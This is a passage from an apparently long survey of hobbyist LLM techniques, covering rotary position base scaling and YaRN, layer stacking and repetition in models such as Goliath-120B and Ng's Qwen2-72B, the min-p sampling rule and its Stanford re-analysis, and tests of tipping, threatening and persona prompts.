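If the sum falls below zero, the token pays more attention to random tokens than to similar ones. A larger base keeps the sum positive for longer. The group calculated the smallest base that works for each context length:

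| Context length | Smallest base |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27,000 |
| 8,000 | 84,000 |
| 32,000 | 640,000 |
| 128,000 | 7.8 million |
| 1 million | 510 million |

The researchers also tested the idea in reverse by training a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 4,096-token texts with a base of 100. The model could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens.

For 8,000 tokens, the required base is twice what bloc97's formula gives for a fourfold extension, and very close to the 82,700 that bloc97 used in practice. The match may be partly luck. Men and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is not strict, because information can travel further by passing through several layers. Llama 2 has a window of 4,096 and a base of 10,000, well below what their limit requires for that window.

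These results weaken the evidence that hobbyists had relied on in 2023. When Men and colleagues extended Llama 2 to 32,000 tokens, a base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very poor retrieval. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and most of those predictions depend on nearby text. A comparison such as 10.39 against 7.03 therefore shows that a model still writes sensibly deep into a document, but not that it can use information from the beginning.

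Before accepting YaRN into llama.cpp in the fall of 2023, Gerganov questioned the usual retrieval test, which hides a five-digit number in a long stretch of filler. He suspected that a model that dropped old text as it went along would also pass, but when he tried this, the model failed. Peng and colleagues' YaRN versions of Llama 2 found the number more than 99 percent of the time at up to 128,000 tokens. This is a real success, but finding one number in meaningless filler is much easier than answering questions about a long report.

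A base can also be too high. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) derives an upper limit from the precision of computer arithmetic. As the base grows, the slowest rotation becomes so small between tokens that rounding erases it. The limit is 1/ε, where ε is the relative rounding error of the number format. For standard 32-bit numbers that is roughly 8 million, barely above Men's minimum for 128,000 tokens. If both limits were exact, no single base would work for much longer texts, but both come from simplified models, and Llama 2 already violates one of them.

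### Adoption by AI companies

Within two months of the Reddit post, Meta released Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 for programmers, with the base raised from 10,000 to 1,000,000 (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023, *Code Llama*). Meta fine-tuned the models on texts of 16,384 tokens, and they remained stable up to about 100,000. Peng and colleagues identify this as bloc97's method under another name, "adjusted base frequency". That is fair for the basic idea, but Meta chose a round number far above what the formula would suggest and described the change as a variation on its own Position Interpolation. Peng and colleagues also say that Alibaba's first Qwen model used emozilla's dynamic version.

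Later models started with a higher base. Llama 3 used a base of 500,000 for a window of 8,192 tokens, and version 0.2 of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model used 1,000,000 for 32,768 tokens. Both bases are well above Men's minimum. According to the documentation of the software project Forgather, Meta used a version of the by-parts rule when it extended Llama 3's window further.

YaRN became a standard step in building open-weight models. DeepSeek used it to extend the context window of V3, the model underlying R1, from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000, with only 1,000 training steps for each stage. OpenAI used it to give its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, a window of 131,072 tokens. The survey *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) lists the informal posts by bloc97 and emozilla alongside conference papers.

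Companies that sell access to closed models rarely explain how the models work, so it is unclear how much the hobbyists contributed to the longest windows. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that the longest available windows had grown about 30-fold per year since mid-2023. Better hardware, more efficient attention programs and training on longer documents must account for part of that growth.

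Users of open-weight models can partly choose the context window. Several of the larger Qwen3 models, which Alibaba released in 2025, were set to 32,768 tokens by default, and Alibaba explained how to extend this to 131,072 by turning on YaRN in a settings file. Someone who tested one of these models without changing the settings would have tried only a quarter of the length Alibaba supported.

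## Stacking and repeating layers, 2023 to 2026

Some hobbyists rearranged the layers of existing models. In November 2023, a user called alpindale released Goliath-120B, which stacked overlapping blocks of layers from two models. In 2024, David Noel Ng modified Alibaba's Qwen2-72B to run seven of its layers twice, and the result took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Neither trained the rearranged model afterwards.

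### Goliath-120B

Goliath's two parents, Xwin and Euryale, are fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 80 layers. OpenRouter's *Goliath 120B* (2023) gives the release date as November 10, 2023. Instead of averaging the parents' weights, alpindale used mergekit to cut both models into blocks and stack the blocks alternately. According to alpindale, in *goliath 120b*, the stack begins with Xwin's layers 0 to 15, followed by Euryale's 8 to 23, Xwin's 17 to 31 and Euryale's 25 to 39. It continues this way up to Xwin's layer 79. The nine blocks contain

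16 + 16 + 7 × 15 = 137 layers

Layer 15 normally passes its output to layer 16, but in Goliath that output goes to layer 8 of the other parent, which in training had received only the output of layer 7. The stack has eight of these joins, and each goes back seven or eight layers. As a result, 57 of the 80 layer positions run twice, once with each parent's weights.

The "Benchmarks" section of alpindale's page contained only the words "Coming soon", so it gave no evidence that Goliath was better than the two models it combined. Ng later called it astounding that "the damn thing functioned at all." Other hobbyists copied the recipe. *miquliz 120b GGUF*, for example, lists the same layer ranges for a different pair of models. One participant in a later discussion recalled that small creators made such models mostly for entertainment, and that few people outside local-model groups on Reddit,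 4chan and Discord were interested.

### Why a rearranged model still works

A layer in a modern language model doesn't replace its input. It calculates a change and adds it:

output = x + F(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents a token, and F(x) is the layer's change to it. The path that carries x forward unchanged is called a residual connection. Because all the layers add to the same list, each position in the list tends to keep roughly the same meaning from one layer to the next after training. Layer 8 can therefore partly use layer 15's output, which is still the original list plus some additions.

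The two parent models also have to use the list in much the same way. Xwin and Euryale probably do, because both started from Llama 2. Weight averaging also depends on a shared starting point.

*The Curse of Depth* (2025), by Wenfang Sun and colleagues, adds another reason why repeating a deep layer does little harm. In the most common layer design, the numbers in the list grow as they pass through the model, so each deep layer's change is small in comparison, and its output is nearly the same as its input. But this can't explain why repeating a layer would improve a model, since a layer that changes almost nothing the first time should also change almost nothing the second time.

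### Ng's search for layers worth repeating

Ng had spent about five years at a neurobiology institute and did this work as a hobby. He had hoped to write it up as a research paper, but gave up and started a blog. In March 2026, posting as dnhkng (2026), he announced the results on the discussion site Hacker News in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*.

The two graphics cards had 48 gigabytes of memory between them, and Qwen2-72B takes up about 144 at 16 bits per weight, so the experiment depended on home quantization. Ng tried repeating every possible block of consecutive layers. An 80-layer model has 81 places where a block can start or end, which gives

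81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 blocks

or 3,241 configurations with the unmodified model. Full benchmarks on all of these would have taken far too long, so Ng used two small tests. One asked for the answers to hard arithmetic problems with no written working, and the other asked how strongly people in short scenes would feel various emotions. The models often got the arithmetic almost right but dropped the last digit or swapped two digits, so Ng gave partial credit.

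The best configuration repeated layers 45 to 51. In a model with only six layers, numbered 0 to 5, repeating layers 2 and 3 would give this path:

0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5

The only new connection runs from layer 3 back to layer 2. In Ng's model, the text passes through layers 0 to 51, then 45 to 51 again, then 52 to 79, for a total of 87 layers. Each token takes about 9 percent more computation. The repeated layers can share one copy of their weights, but the second pass needs some extra working memory.

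Ng claimed gains on all of the leaderboard's benchmarks, but his results table showed gains on five out of six. Scores rose by 17.7 percent on MuSR (a test of reasoning about long stories), 8.2 percent on competition math, 2.6 percent on graduate-level science questions, 2.5 percent on hard reasoning tasks and 0.3 percent on general knowledge. The score fell by 2 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

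These are percentages of the original scores, which make the gains look larger than they were. The average rose by just over one point, from 43.6 to 44.75. If repeating layers can't improve such a model by more than this, someone who tested Qwen2-72B before its release without knowing the trick would have underrated it only slightly.

Ng applied the repeat to another person's fine-tune of Qwen2-72B, which already scored well, so first place on the leaderboard is weaker evidence than the gains above. Those gains are measured against that fine-tune, which isolates the effect of the repeat. Because Ng chose the block using two tests of his own and not the leaderboard's questions, lucky selection is less of a concern than it was for the merged models on the same leaderboard.

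Ng also pointed out that descendants of his model still held the top four places on the leaderboard in 2026. This means little because Hugging Face had retired the leaderboard in 2025, so no newer model could replace them.

### The idea of a functional anatomy

Ng's explanation is that training divides a model into groups of layers with different functions. Early layers convert words into an internal representation, middle layers reason over it, and late layers convert the result back into words. In his account, repeating the middle group gives the model more computation for reasoning, while repeating the others disrupts the conversion. In his scan, repeating a single layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse. He concluded that a circuit of about seven layers works only as a whole.

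One of Ng's clues was that models can hold a conversation in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. He thought they had almost certainly never seen such conversations in training, so they must be translating the code into a form they could process as usual. Gwern Branwen objected that web pages and badly decoded emails contain plenty of Base64, and that the training data had almost certainly included conversations in it. Ng, posting as dnhkng, accepted this but replied that the model must still convert the code into its ordinary internal form, because a complete separate system for Base64 seemed implausible. This is a reasonable argument that models translate Base64, but it doesn't show which layers do the translating.

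The best independent support comes from *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues started this work after reading about Ng's. They repeated or removed every block of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and tested the model on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy. Repeating or removing a block that included layers from both sides of layer 6 made accuracy collapse.

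They also compared the next-token predictions read off after each layer. These changed sharply at layer 6 as well, and from layer 25 on they were similar to one another, so the boundaries were in the same places by both measurements. The researchers describe this as a correlation, and they found it in only one model on one benchmark.

### A replication with 50 questions per test

About a week after Ng's announcement, another hobbyist posted *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*. Repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B, a programming model from Mistral, raised its scores out of 50 from 11 to 38 on logical deduction, from 24 to 32 on GSM8K's word problems, and from 36 to 39 on programming tasks. The search and the tests took one evening.

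With so few questions, the programming gain could easily be chance, and the word-problem gain might be too. The logic gain is too large to be chance, but the starting score is suspiciously low for a model of this size. It is about what guessing would give on the version of the test with five answer choices. Devstral may have been giving answers in a format the scoring program didn't recognize, in which case repeating the layers could have fixed the format without improving the reasoning.

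Westerhoff and colleagues reran an earlier study that had trained a small network, called a router, to choose which layers to skip or repeat for each question. The earlier study had reported higher accuracy. In the rerun, the gain came only from better-formatted answers, and using one fixed arrangement for every question did better than the router. With a prompt that already kept the format correct, the router's first choice was the normal layer order on all six models they tested.

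But format is unlikely to explain most of Ng's result, because models didn't have to write anything on four of the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks. The leaderboard compared the probabilities that a model gave to a list of possible answers. A changed preference for a position, such as the first answer in the list, could still have affected those scores. Westerhoff's group found that arrangements selected on MMLU-Pro had adapted to the position of the right answer rather than its content.

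Commenters on the Devstral post raised other objections. One had repeated some layers of Qwen models, chosen by guesswork, and got garbage, which fits Ng's remark that most repeats do harm. Another, 4bpp, argued that repeating layers can only break things, and that the repeat helped because it happened to break something that was harming the model's reasoning. In 4bpp's view, the last stages of training had caused that harm, perhaps by teaching the model to refuse.

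If 4bpp were right, repeating layers should not help a base model, which hasn't been through those stages. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several base versions of Qwen3 and found average gains of about half a point to almost one point. That counts against 4bpp's explanation as a general account, but it could still hold for Ng's model, because the paper used a gentler kind of repeat than he did.

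### Why most repeats do harm

Chen and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin proposed a testable explanation. The layers after a block are trained to use its output after one pass. A second pass pushes that output further in the same direction, possibly beyond anything those layers received in training.

Suppose that a block increases a number by 10 percent. One pass turns 10 into 11, which is what the later layers are used to, and a second full pass turns it into 12.1. The researchers' remedy is to take K smaller steps:

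new x = x + F(x) / K

With two half-steps, 10 becomes 10.5 and then 11.025, close to the usual 11. The idea comes from numerical analysis, where many short steps along a curve usually end up closer to it than a single long step.

The experiments fit this account. On 16 tasks, running a block six times at full strength cut a model's average accuracy by almost 18 points, to 38 percent, while the version with small steps stayed stable for up to 24 repeats. The number of layers in the block also mattered. In a 28-layer Qwen3 model, repeating four middle layers with small steps gained 0.55 points, repeating six lost 0.82, and repeating all 28 lost almost 28.

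The benefits were modest. The paper's largest headline gain was 2.64 points, on MMLU-Pro, but its results tables list the best settings for each model family. In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the settings before scoring a 30-billion-parameter model, and their main method gained 0.2 to 1.1 points on eight benchmarks.

This explains why careless repeats do damage, but it makes Ng's success harder to understand. Small steps are supposed to bring the numbers to nearly the same place as a single pass, only more accurately. Ng instead ran his seven layers a second time at full strength and still got better scores. One possible reason is that the overshoot was mild, since seven layers are a smaller share of an 80-layer model than four are of a 28-layer model, but nobody seems to have tested this.

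### Disagreement about which layers to repeat

If Ng's anatomy applied to language models in general, the best blocks should lie at similar depths in different models. This table gives each block's midpoint as a percentage of the model's depth.

| Source | Model | Layers repeated | Middle of block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Qwen2-72B | 45–51 of 80 | 61 |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 18–22 of 36 | 57 |
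| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, base | 12–15 of 28 | 50 |
| Devstral post | Devstral-24B | 12–14 of 40 | 34 |
| Devstral post | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7–9 of 64 | 13 |

Chen's group found that the best place was between 45 and 60 percent of the way through most of the models it tested, which is close to Ng's figure. In the two results from the Devstral post, the best place was much earlier in the model.

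In *CircuitProbe*, the independent researcher Panuganti (2026) disagrees with Ng more directly. Panuganti proposed a quick method for predicting which layers to repeat, based on how much each layer changes its input. In all nine models examined, the method identified one block in roughly the first quarter of the layers and another at the very end. According to Ng's anatomy, those layers translate and should not run twice.

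The evidence for the early blocks is thin. Panuganti's most dramatic result came from repeating three early layers of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which raised its score on a reasoning test from 29.4 to 70.6 percent. All the scores reported for that test are multiples of one seventeenth, so it probably had only 17 questions. On a broader set of 250 questions, the same change lowered the model's score from 52.8 to 47.2 percent. Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters gained between 0.4 and 4.8 points on those questions, too little to rule out chance. Only a 10-point gain by another small model, TinyLlama, clearly stands out.

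Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, also reported that repeating a model's first layers once or twice often helped a good deal, with or without fine-tuning. This is another apparent conflict with Ng, who found that repeating the first layers did harm. Both findings could be correct, because Eyal's group repeated only the attention step, while Ng repeated whole layers, including the step that processes each token separately.

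### Repeating layers and then training

Researchers had stacked copied layers before Goliath, but they trained the enlarged model afterwards. In January 2020, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers* reported slight gains from copying layers of the early language model BERT and then fine-tuning the larger version.

In December 2023, a month after Goliath, Kim and colleagues at the Korean company Upstage published *SOLAR 10.7B*. They built a 48-layer model from two copies of a 32-layer one, using the first 24 layers of one copy followed by the last 24 of the other, as *LESA* (2025) describes. Models enlarged this way start out worse than the original, but *XMainframe* (2024) reports that they recover quickly with more training. Industry has since adopted the method. The telecommunications company KT used it to expand a model from 8 billion to 11.5 billion parameters, according to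 *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026).

SOLAR repeats only its middle 16 layers, while its first eight and last eight each appear once. This fits Ng's anatomy fairly well, although Ng told readers that SOLAR had copied the whole stack, including organs that a model should have only one of. But those 16 layers are half of the model, and both Ng and Chen's group found that repeating too many layers does harm when no training follows. That may be why SOLAR needed further training.

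A more ambitious approach is to train a model from the start to reuse its layers. Jonas Geiping and colleagues did this in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) with a 3.5-billion-parameter model trained on 800 billion tokens. Between its input and output layers is a block that can run as many times as the user chooses. Extra passes through this block improved the model's accuracy. The "recurrent depth" that OpenAI reportedly planned for Astra is the same general idea.

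Training an existing model to loop takes less compute than training a looped model from scratch. *RecurTrace* (2026) looped three layers near the middle of several Qwen3 models, treating the earlier layers as an encoder and the later ones as a decoder, much as Ng does. Looping layers at other positions worked about as well or somewhat worse, so the exact position seems to matter less once a model has trained with the loop.

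In *One Model, Two Paths*, Shen, Zhao and Li (2026) trained small eight-layer models to run the middle four layers twice. A model trained only for this looped path had about 1 percent lower perplexity on it than a model given ordinary training, but about 19 percent higher perplexity when it ran each layer only once. Training for both paths together avoided most of this increase. The weights that suit two passes evidently differ somewhat from those that suit one, so repeating layers without further training, as Ng did, uses weights fitted to a single pass.

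### Whether the extra computation is worth it

Most of these studies compared a model with repeated layers to the same model without the repeats. Rhea Sukthanker and Pashmina Cameron at Microsoft thought this comparison unfairly favored repetition, because repeating layers uses more computation. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026), their paper, therefore set two tests. A looped model had to beat an otherwise identical model with the same training but no loop. It also had to beat the best use of the same amount of computation without a loop, such as letting the model write longer answers.

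The first experiment used an untrained loop of nine layers in Qwen3-8B, the kind of change a hobbyist could make. Accuracy rose from 89.4 to 91.4 percent on GSM8K and from 76.0 to 76.6 percent on harder math problems, but neither change was statistically significant. Qwen3-14B scored 80.2 percent on the harder problems and took about a third more time than the looped model.

They then trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with loops. Only the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, passed both tests. Its average on the two math benchmarks rose from 44.2 to 48.3 percent. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models gained nothing, even on benchmarks where the 4-billion model had room to improve, since the 9-billion model scored up to 13 points higher.

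Part of the small model's gain came from giving an answer more often, since small models tend to repeat themselves until they run out of space. Without the loop, a rule that made the model stop and answer in time raised its score to about 54 percent, more than the loop alone had. When the versions with and without the loop both used the rule, the loop still added about 2.5 points for the same amount of computation. The researchers don't know why the loop helped only the small model.

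Panuganti also found gains mainly in small models, while Ng's came from one with 72 billion parameters. Neither Panuganti nor the Microsoft researchers looped a model anywhere near that size, so the later experiments don't refute Ng's result, but they do make it risky to assume that his method works on large models in general. Ng said in replies on Hacker News that the method also worked on mixture-of-experts models, but he gave no scores there.

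### How much of the effect is explained

The effect is partly explained. Residual connections give a good reason why a model still works after its layers are rearranged, and Chen's experiments show why repeating layers at full strength usually damages it. Making the steps smaller removed most of the damage, which supports Chen's explanation.

It is still unclear what caused the improvement. Extra depth is a plausible cause, because a model that answers without writing out its working can do only as many calculations in a row as it has layers. Ng's arithmetic test required answers without working, and repeating layers added seven to his model. But a score can also rise because the model formats its answers better, prefers different answers, or recovers from harm done by fine-tuning, and no study has separated these causes in Ng's own model.

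An experimenter could start by replacing the second pass through layers 45 to 51 with a random change of the same size. If the scores rose anyway, the layers' extra calculations could not be the reason. Another test would compare the original model with the one that repeats layers on problems that need a known number of consecutive steps, with no written working allowed. If the repeat helps by letting the model compute more steps in a row, it should help most on problems slightly too long for the original.

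## Community techniques that testing did not bear out, 2023 to 2026

Repeating layers raised Ng's benchmark scores, though nobody knows exactly why. Some other popular techniques have done worse in controlled tests. The best documented is min-p, a rule for choosing a model's next token that a hobbyist called kalomaze devised in 2023. It spread to many programs for running models at home, and a paper about it won a prominent slot at a leading AI conference. Researchers at Stanford University later reviewed the evidence and found little sign that min-p produced better text.

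### Which tokens may be drawn

Sampling from a model's whole vocabulary is risky. Each of the thousands of unsuitable tokens is very unlikely, but their combined probability can reach several percent, and one nonsensical word can spoil everything after it because the model continues from it.

Users can also set a temperature, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together, which makes the text more varied but also produces more nonsense.

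The most common safeguard, top-p, takes tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p, and discards the rest. Min-p instead compares each token with the likeliest one, and keeps it if

probability of the token ≥ m × probability of the likeliest token

where m is usually 0.05 or 0.1. The program then rescales the probabilities of the tokens it has kept.

The paper on min-p, *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), has an example in which the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1 percent. These are the chances of drawing each token under the two rules.

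| Token | Original | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Second | 7 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p stops after three tokens because their probabilities add up to 90 percent (80 + 7 + 3). Min-p's cutoff is 0.1 × 80 = 8 percent, so only the first token passes. If the most likely token had a 10 percent probability, the cutoff would drop to 1 percent and many more tokens could pass.

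Top-p and min-p differ most at high temperatures. Given a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of", a model gave "light" a probability of 98.3 percent. At a temperature of 3, that fell to 34.4 percent. Top-p then had to include many poor choices to reach a total probability of 90 percent, while min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight".

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that Xiang Lisa Li's group had already used the cutoff as one part of a more complicated method that compares a strong model with a weak one. Kalomaze's contribution was to use the cutoff alone.

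### From a hobbyist's idea to a conference paper

Kalomaze, Georgi Gerganov and cebtenzzre added the Min-P rule to llama.cpp in *samplers : Min-P sampler implementation* and turned it on by default. On November 23, 2023, kalomaze asked Hugging Face to add it to Transformers, a widely used programming library, writing in *Min P style sampling* (kalomaze, 2023) that the method "subjectively seems to improve results across the board."

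João Gante, who helped maintain the library, liked the idea but wanted more evidence than a few examples. The library already had three similar rules. People had preferred one of them to top-p in a blind test with a sample of 294, but hardly anyone used it afterwards. Gante suggested a blind comparison of min-p and top-p with more than 1,000 samples and offered the computing power for it. Kalomaze replied that popularity was better evidence than usual here because measures such as perplexity were unreliable, and Gante agreed about perplexity.

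The next evidence in the discussion was a set of benchmark results rather than a blind test. Minh Nguyen, who was writing a paper with kalomaze, posted them in April 2024 after about four hours of adjusting settings, and Gante accepted them. Another user complained that Hugging Face had made people "prove what the community already knows." A few months earlier, aikitoria (2024) had been more careful in *Feature Request*, asking another project to add min-p because it gave more useful results, "or at least feels like it does."

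The finished paper credits the original idea to Andrew Baker, who posted as kalomaze. It reports these percentages of correct answers for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| 1.0 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
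| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18.4 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 26.3 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 24.6 |

Min-p's large leads are all at temperatures where top-p had broken down. The model scored 39.4 percent on the math problems when it picked the likeliest token every time, which is higher than any figure in the table. Guessing would score 25 percent on GPQA, so min-p's 24.6 percent at a temperature of 3 means only that the model could still write a readable answer, not that it could work out the correct one.

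Nguyen's group also paid people to rate stories by Llama 3 from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The group excluded participants who had failed attention checks, which left 54, and reported that min-p scored consistently higher than top-p. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which chose it for an oral presentation.

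### The Stanford re-analysis

According to a blog post by Schaeffer (2025), a Stanford PhD student spent three months trying to improve on min-p and concluded that all sampling rules were about equally good and that selective reporting could make any of them look best. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) gives the full critique.

The critics first challenged the human ratings. The paper had left out participants' scores for stories written with no cutoff, a third of the data, which Nguyen's group later added to the results table. The paper had also based its claim of a consistent advantage on one statistical test that pooled all the settings, including some where top-p had p = 0.1, which makes the stories nearly identical. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the settings meant to give diverse stories. Min-p was significantly better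 in five of them at the 5 percent level, but in only one after correcting for the number of tests.

That is weak support for min-p, but it doesn't show that the rule has no effect. Min-p had the highest average in all six comparisons of the three methods, though by as little as 0.06 points. The bigger problem is that every participant read the same three stories for each setting. Ratings from 54 people can establish fairly well which of those stories they liked, but three stories per setting are too few to learn much about the rule that produced them.

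Nguyen's group replied with a second study. They had found that their software applied the temperature after the cutoff, which made the choice of rule matter less. The new study reversed the order and used one complete story per setting. At a temperature of 3, min-p with m = 0.1 scored 5.80 for quality and top-p with p = 0.9 scored 1.23. However, min-p scored 7.57 at a temperature of 1, so a user who wanted good stories had no reason to go higher.

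Greater diversity could be such a reason, but the two sides disagree about one of the diversity scores. The paper reports a score of 7.80 for min-p at a temperature of 2 with m = 0.05, the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 5.80 from the published data, but a later version of the paper still has 7.80. If 5.80 is correct, no high-temperature setting clearly beat min-p at a temperature of 1.

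The second dispute was about tuning, meaning how many settings researchers try for each method before reporting the best. Schaeffer's group tested four sampling rules on GSM8K with nine models, each in a base and a chat version, at 31 temperatures and up to six cutoff settings. They then drew the same number of settings at random for each rule and compared the best scores. The choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 versions, and top-p did better for the other three.

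Nguyen's group objected that the test had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied that format from the group's own example code. They reran the test with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now came out ahead on two chat versions of Google's Gemma 2.

In the paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing the rules at fixed temperatures by saying that users generally pick a temperature and keep it, and that the cutoffs came from common recommendations and earlier research. They also tried 20 combinations of settings for each rule and found that min-p gave a better balance of accuracy and variety. The defense has some merit, since a rule that tolerates a badly chosen temperature is useful to people who don't want to experiment, but this is a narrower claim than saying that min-p generally improves quality and diversity.

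Tuning also mattered in a test where GPT-4 Turbo compared stories written using min-p or top-p with stories written without a cutoff. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p got about twice as much tuning as top-p. The min-p paper originally reported the higher of two win rates for min-p, 52.01 percent, and the lower of two for top-p, 50.07 percent. It now gives top-p's higher figure, 50.43 percent. The margin of error is about 3.7 points, so none of these numbers shows a difference. The best of 39 runs, with min-p at a temperature of 1.5, won 56.5 percent of its comparisons. A run with the same settings and a different random seed won 52.9 percent. Such a drop is common when people pick the best of many noisy results and then repeat it.

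The third dispute was about min-p's popularity. In the submitted paper, Nguyen's group said that more than 54,000 GitHub projects used min-p and had 1.1 million stars between them. Three of the paper's four reviewers praised this adoption. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of the leading language model projects and got only 453,000. Nguyen's group explained that their GitHub search for the method's name had brought up many false matches, and they withdrew both figures.

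The revised paper lists well-known programs that include min-p and counts their stars. Schaeffer's group compared this to publishing a book and then claiming credit for the library. Nguyen's group replied that direct usage figures are hard to get, and that a narrower search still found over 13,000 matching files. Min-p was clearly widespread, but adoption is poor evidence of quality when programs such as llama.cpp enable it by default.

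### Later sampling rules

In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (April 2026), Schaeffer reported that conferences had rejected the critique several times, and that one had sent it for an ethics review because it might imply misconduct. This is one side's account. Schaeffer now called the adoption figures "fabricated", but the evidence supports only the milder charge of a careless search.

Schaeffer also found familiar problems in *p-less Sampling* (2025), which ICLR chose for an oral presentation in 2026. The paper's main tests used only one default setting for each rival rule, such as p = 0.9 for top-p. In a wider search on one model, top-p with p = 0.4 scored 0.264 on the paper's combined measure of accuracy across temperatures, compared with 0.267 for the new rule.

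*Min-k Sampling* (2026), which introduced another new rule, properly reported an inconclusive result. In 200 comparisons with a rival, people preferred min-k 75 times and the rival 67 times, with 58 ties. The difference was not statistically significant. If people do prefer min-k by that margin, a test would need roughly 2,500 comparisons, not counting ties, to have a good chance of detecting it.

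### Tips, threats and expert personas

Prompting advice is even easier to pass on than a sampling rule because anyone with a chatbot can try it. Users have recommended offering the model money for a correct answer or threatening it. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them."

Lennart Meincke's group at the Wharton School tested this advice in August 2025. Aktagon's *Do Threats and Tips Actually Improve AI Performance?* (2026) reports that the group compared nine prompts with a baseline on two difficult benchmarks, running nearly 5,000 trials for each prompt on each model. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and two versions of Google's Gemini Flash. If the group asked every question 25 times, as in its study of step-by-step prompts, those trials would cover about 200 questions.

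Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) reported in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* that neither offering a model a tip nor threatening it had a meaningful overall effect on accuracy. Accuracy on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically with the prompt, but the group found no way to predict which questions a given prompt would help.

The advice to offer a model a tip could have caught on through chance successes. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly half the time. Someone gets a wrong answer, offers a $100 tip and asks again. The second answer will be right half the time even if the tip does nothing. People usually try a trick after a failure, so a useless trick will often seem to have fixed the problem.

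The group also tested personas, such as telling the model that it is a world-class physicist. According to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy, and experts in the wrong subject sometimes lowered it. Telling the model to be a layperson or a toddler often lowered it too. The AI Dungeon players also used characters, but later experiments on step-by-step prompting suggest that the written steps were what helped, so the findings don't conflict.

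These tests measured accuracy on hard academic questions. A tip might still make a model write a longer answer, and a persona can change its style. The results cover only models from 2024 and 2025, so they can't show whether tipping an earlier chatbot helped.

### How many useless tricks would look good

Nobody knows how many tricks people have tried since 2020, but the number is probably in the thousands. Suppose 1,000 of them are useless, and each gets one fair test that a useless trick has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. About 50 will pass. If their inventors post the results and everyone else stays quiet, readers will see about 50 successes and no failures.

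Some tricks do work. The table shows the expected test results for 1,000 tricks, depending on how many are useful and assuming that a useful trick passes 80 percent of the time.

| Useful tricks | Useful ones that pass | Useless ones that pass | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 50 | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

A list of successes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tricks people tried and how many were useful. Repeating the test helps a great deal. In the middle row, a second independent test would leave about 32 useful tricks and two useless ones.

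Real tests are often lenient enough for a useless trick to pass by chance. If its inventor tries 20 different settings, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. Many community tricks were never tested.

Leaderboards make the problem worse because they rank the luckiest entries highest, which matters when the real differences between models are as small as the average gain from merging. They also reward contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a benchmark's questions but has memorized the answers to a random fifth of the benchmark. It will score 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 percent without being any better at new questions.

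Schaeffer and colleagues mention that the models they tested may have been trained on GSM8K, which also has some ambiguous or mislabeled questions. This has a limited effect on a comparison of sampling rules, because each rule is tested on the same model, although memorized answers could hide a real difference. Contamination is more serious for fine-tunes and merges of them, because a fine-tune may have been trained on test questions that were not in its base model's training data.

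### Measuring the success rate

To estimate how often community tricks work, researchers would need a sample of tricks chosen without regard to whether they worked. They could draw it at random from a forum archive, such as the r/LocalLLaMA posts that Lee and colleagues collected. They would have to define success for each trick before testing it on several models with new questions. They would also have to tune the trick and the ordinary method equally, and publish every result.

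The share of tricks that pass would still need a correction for luck. If s is that share, a is the chance that a useless trick passes and w is the chance that a useful one does, then

share that really work = (s − a) / (w − a)

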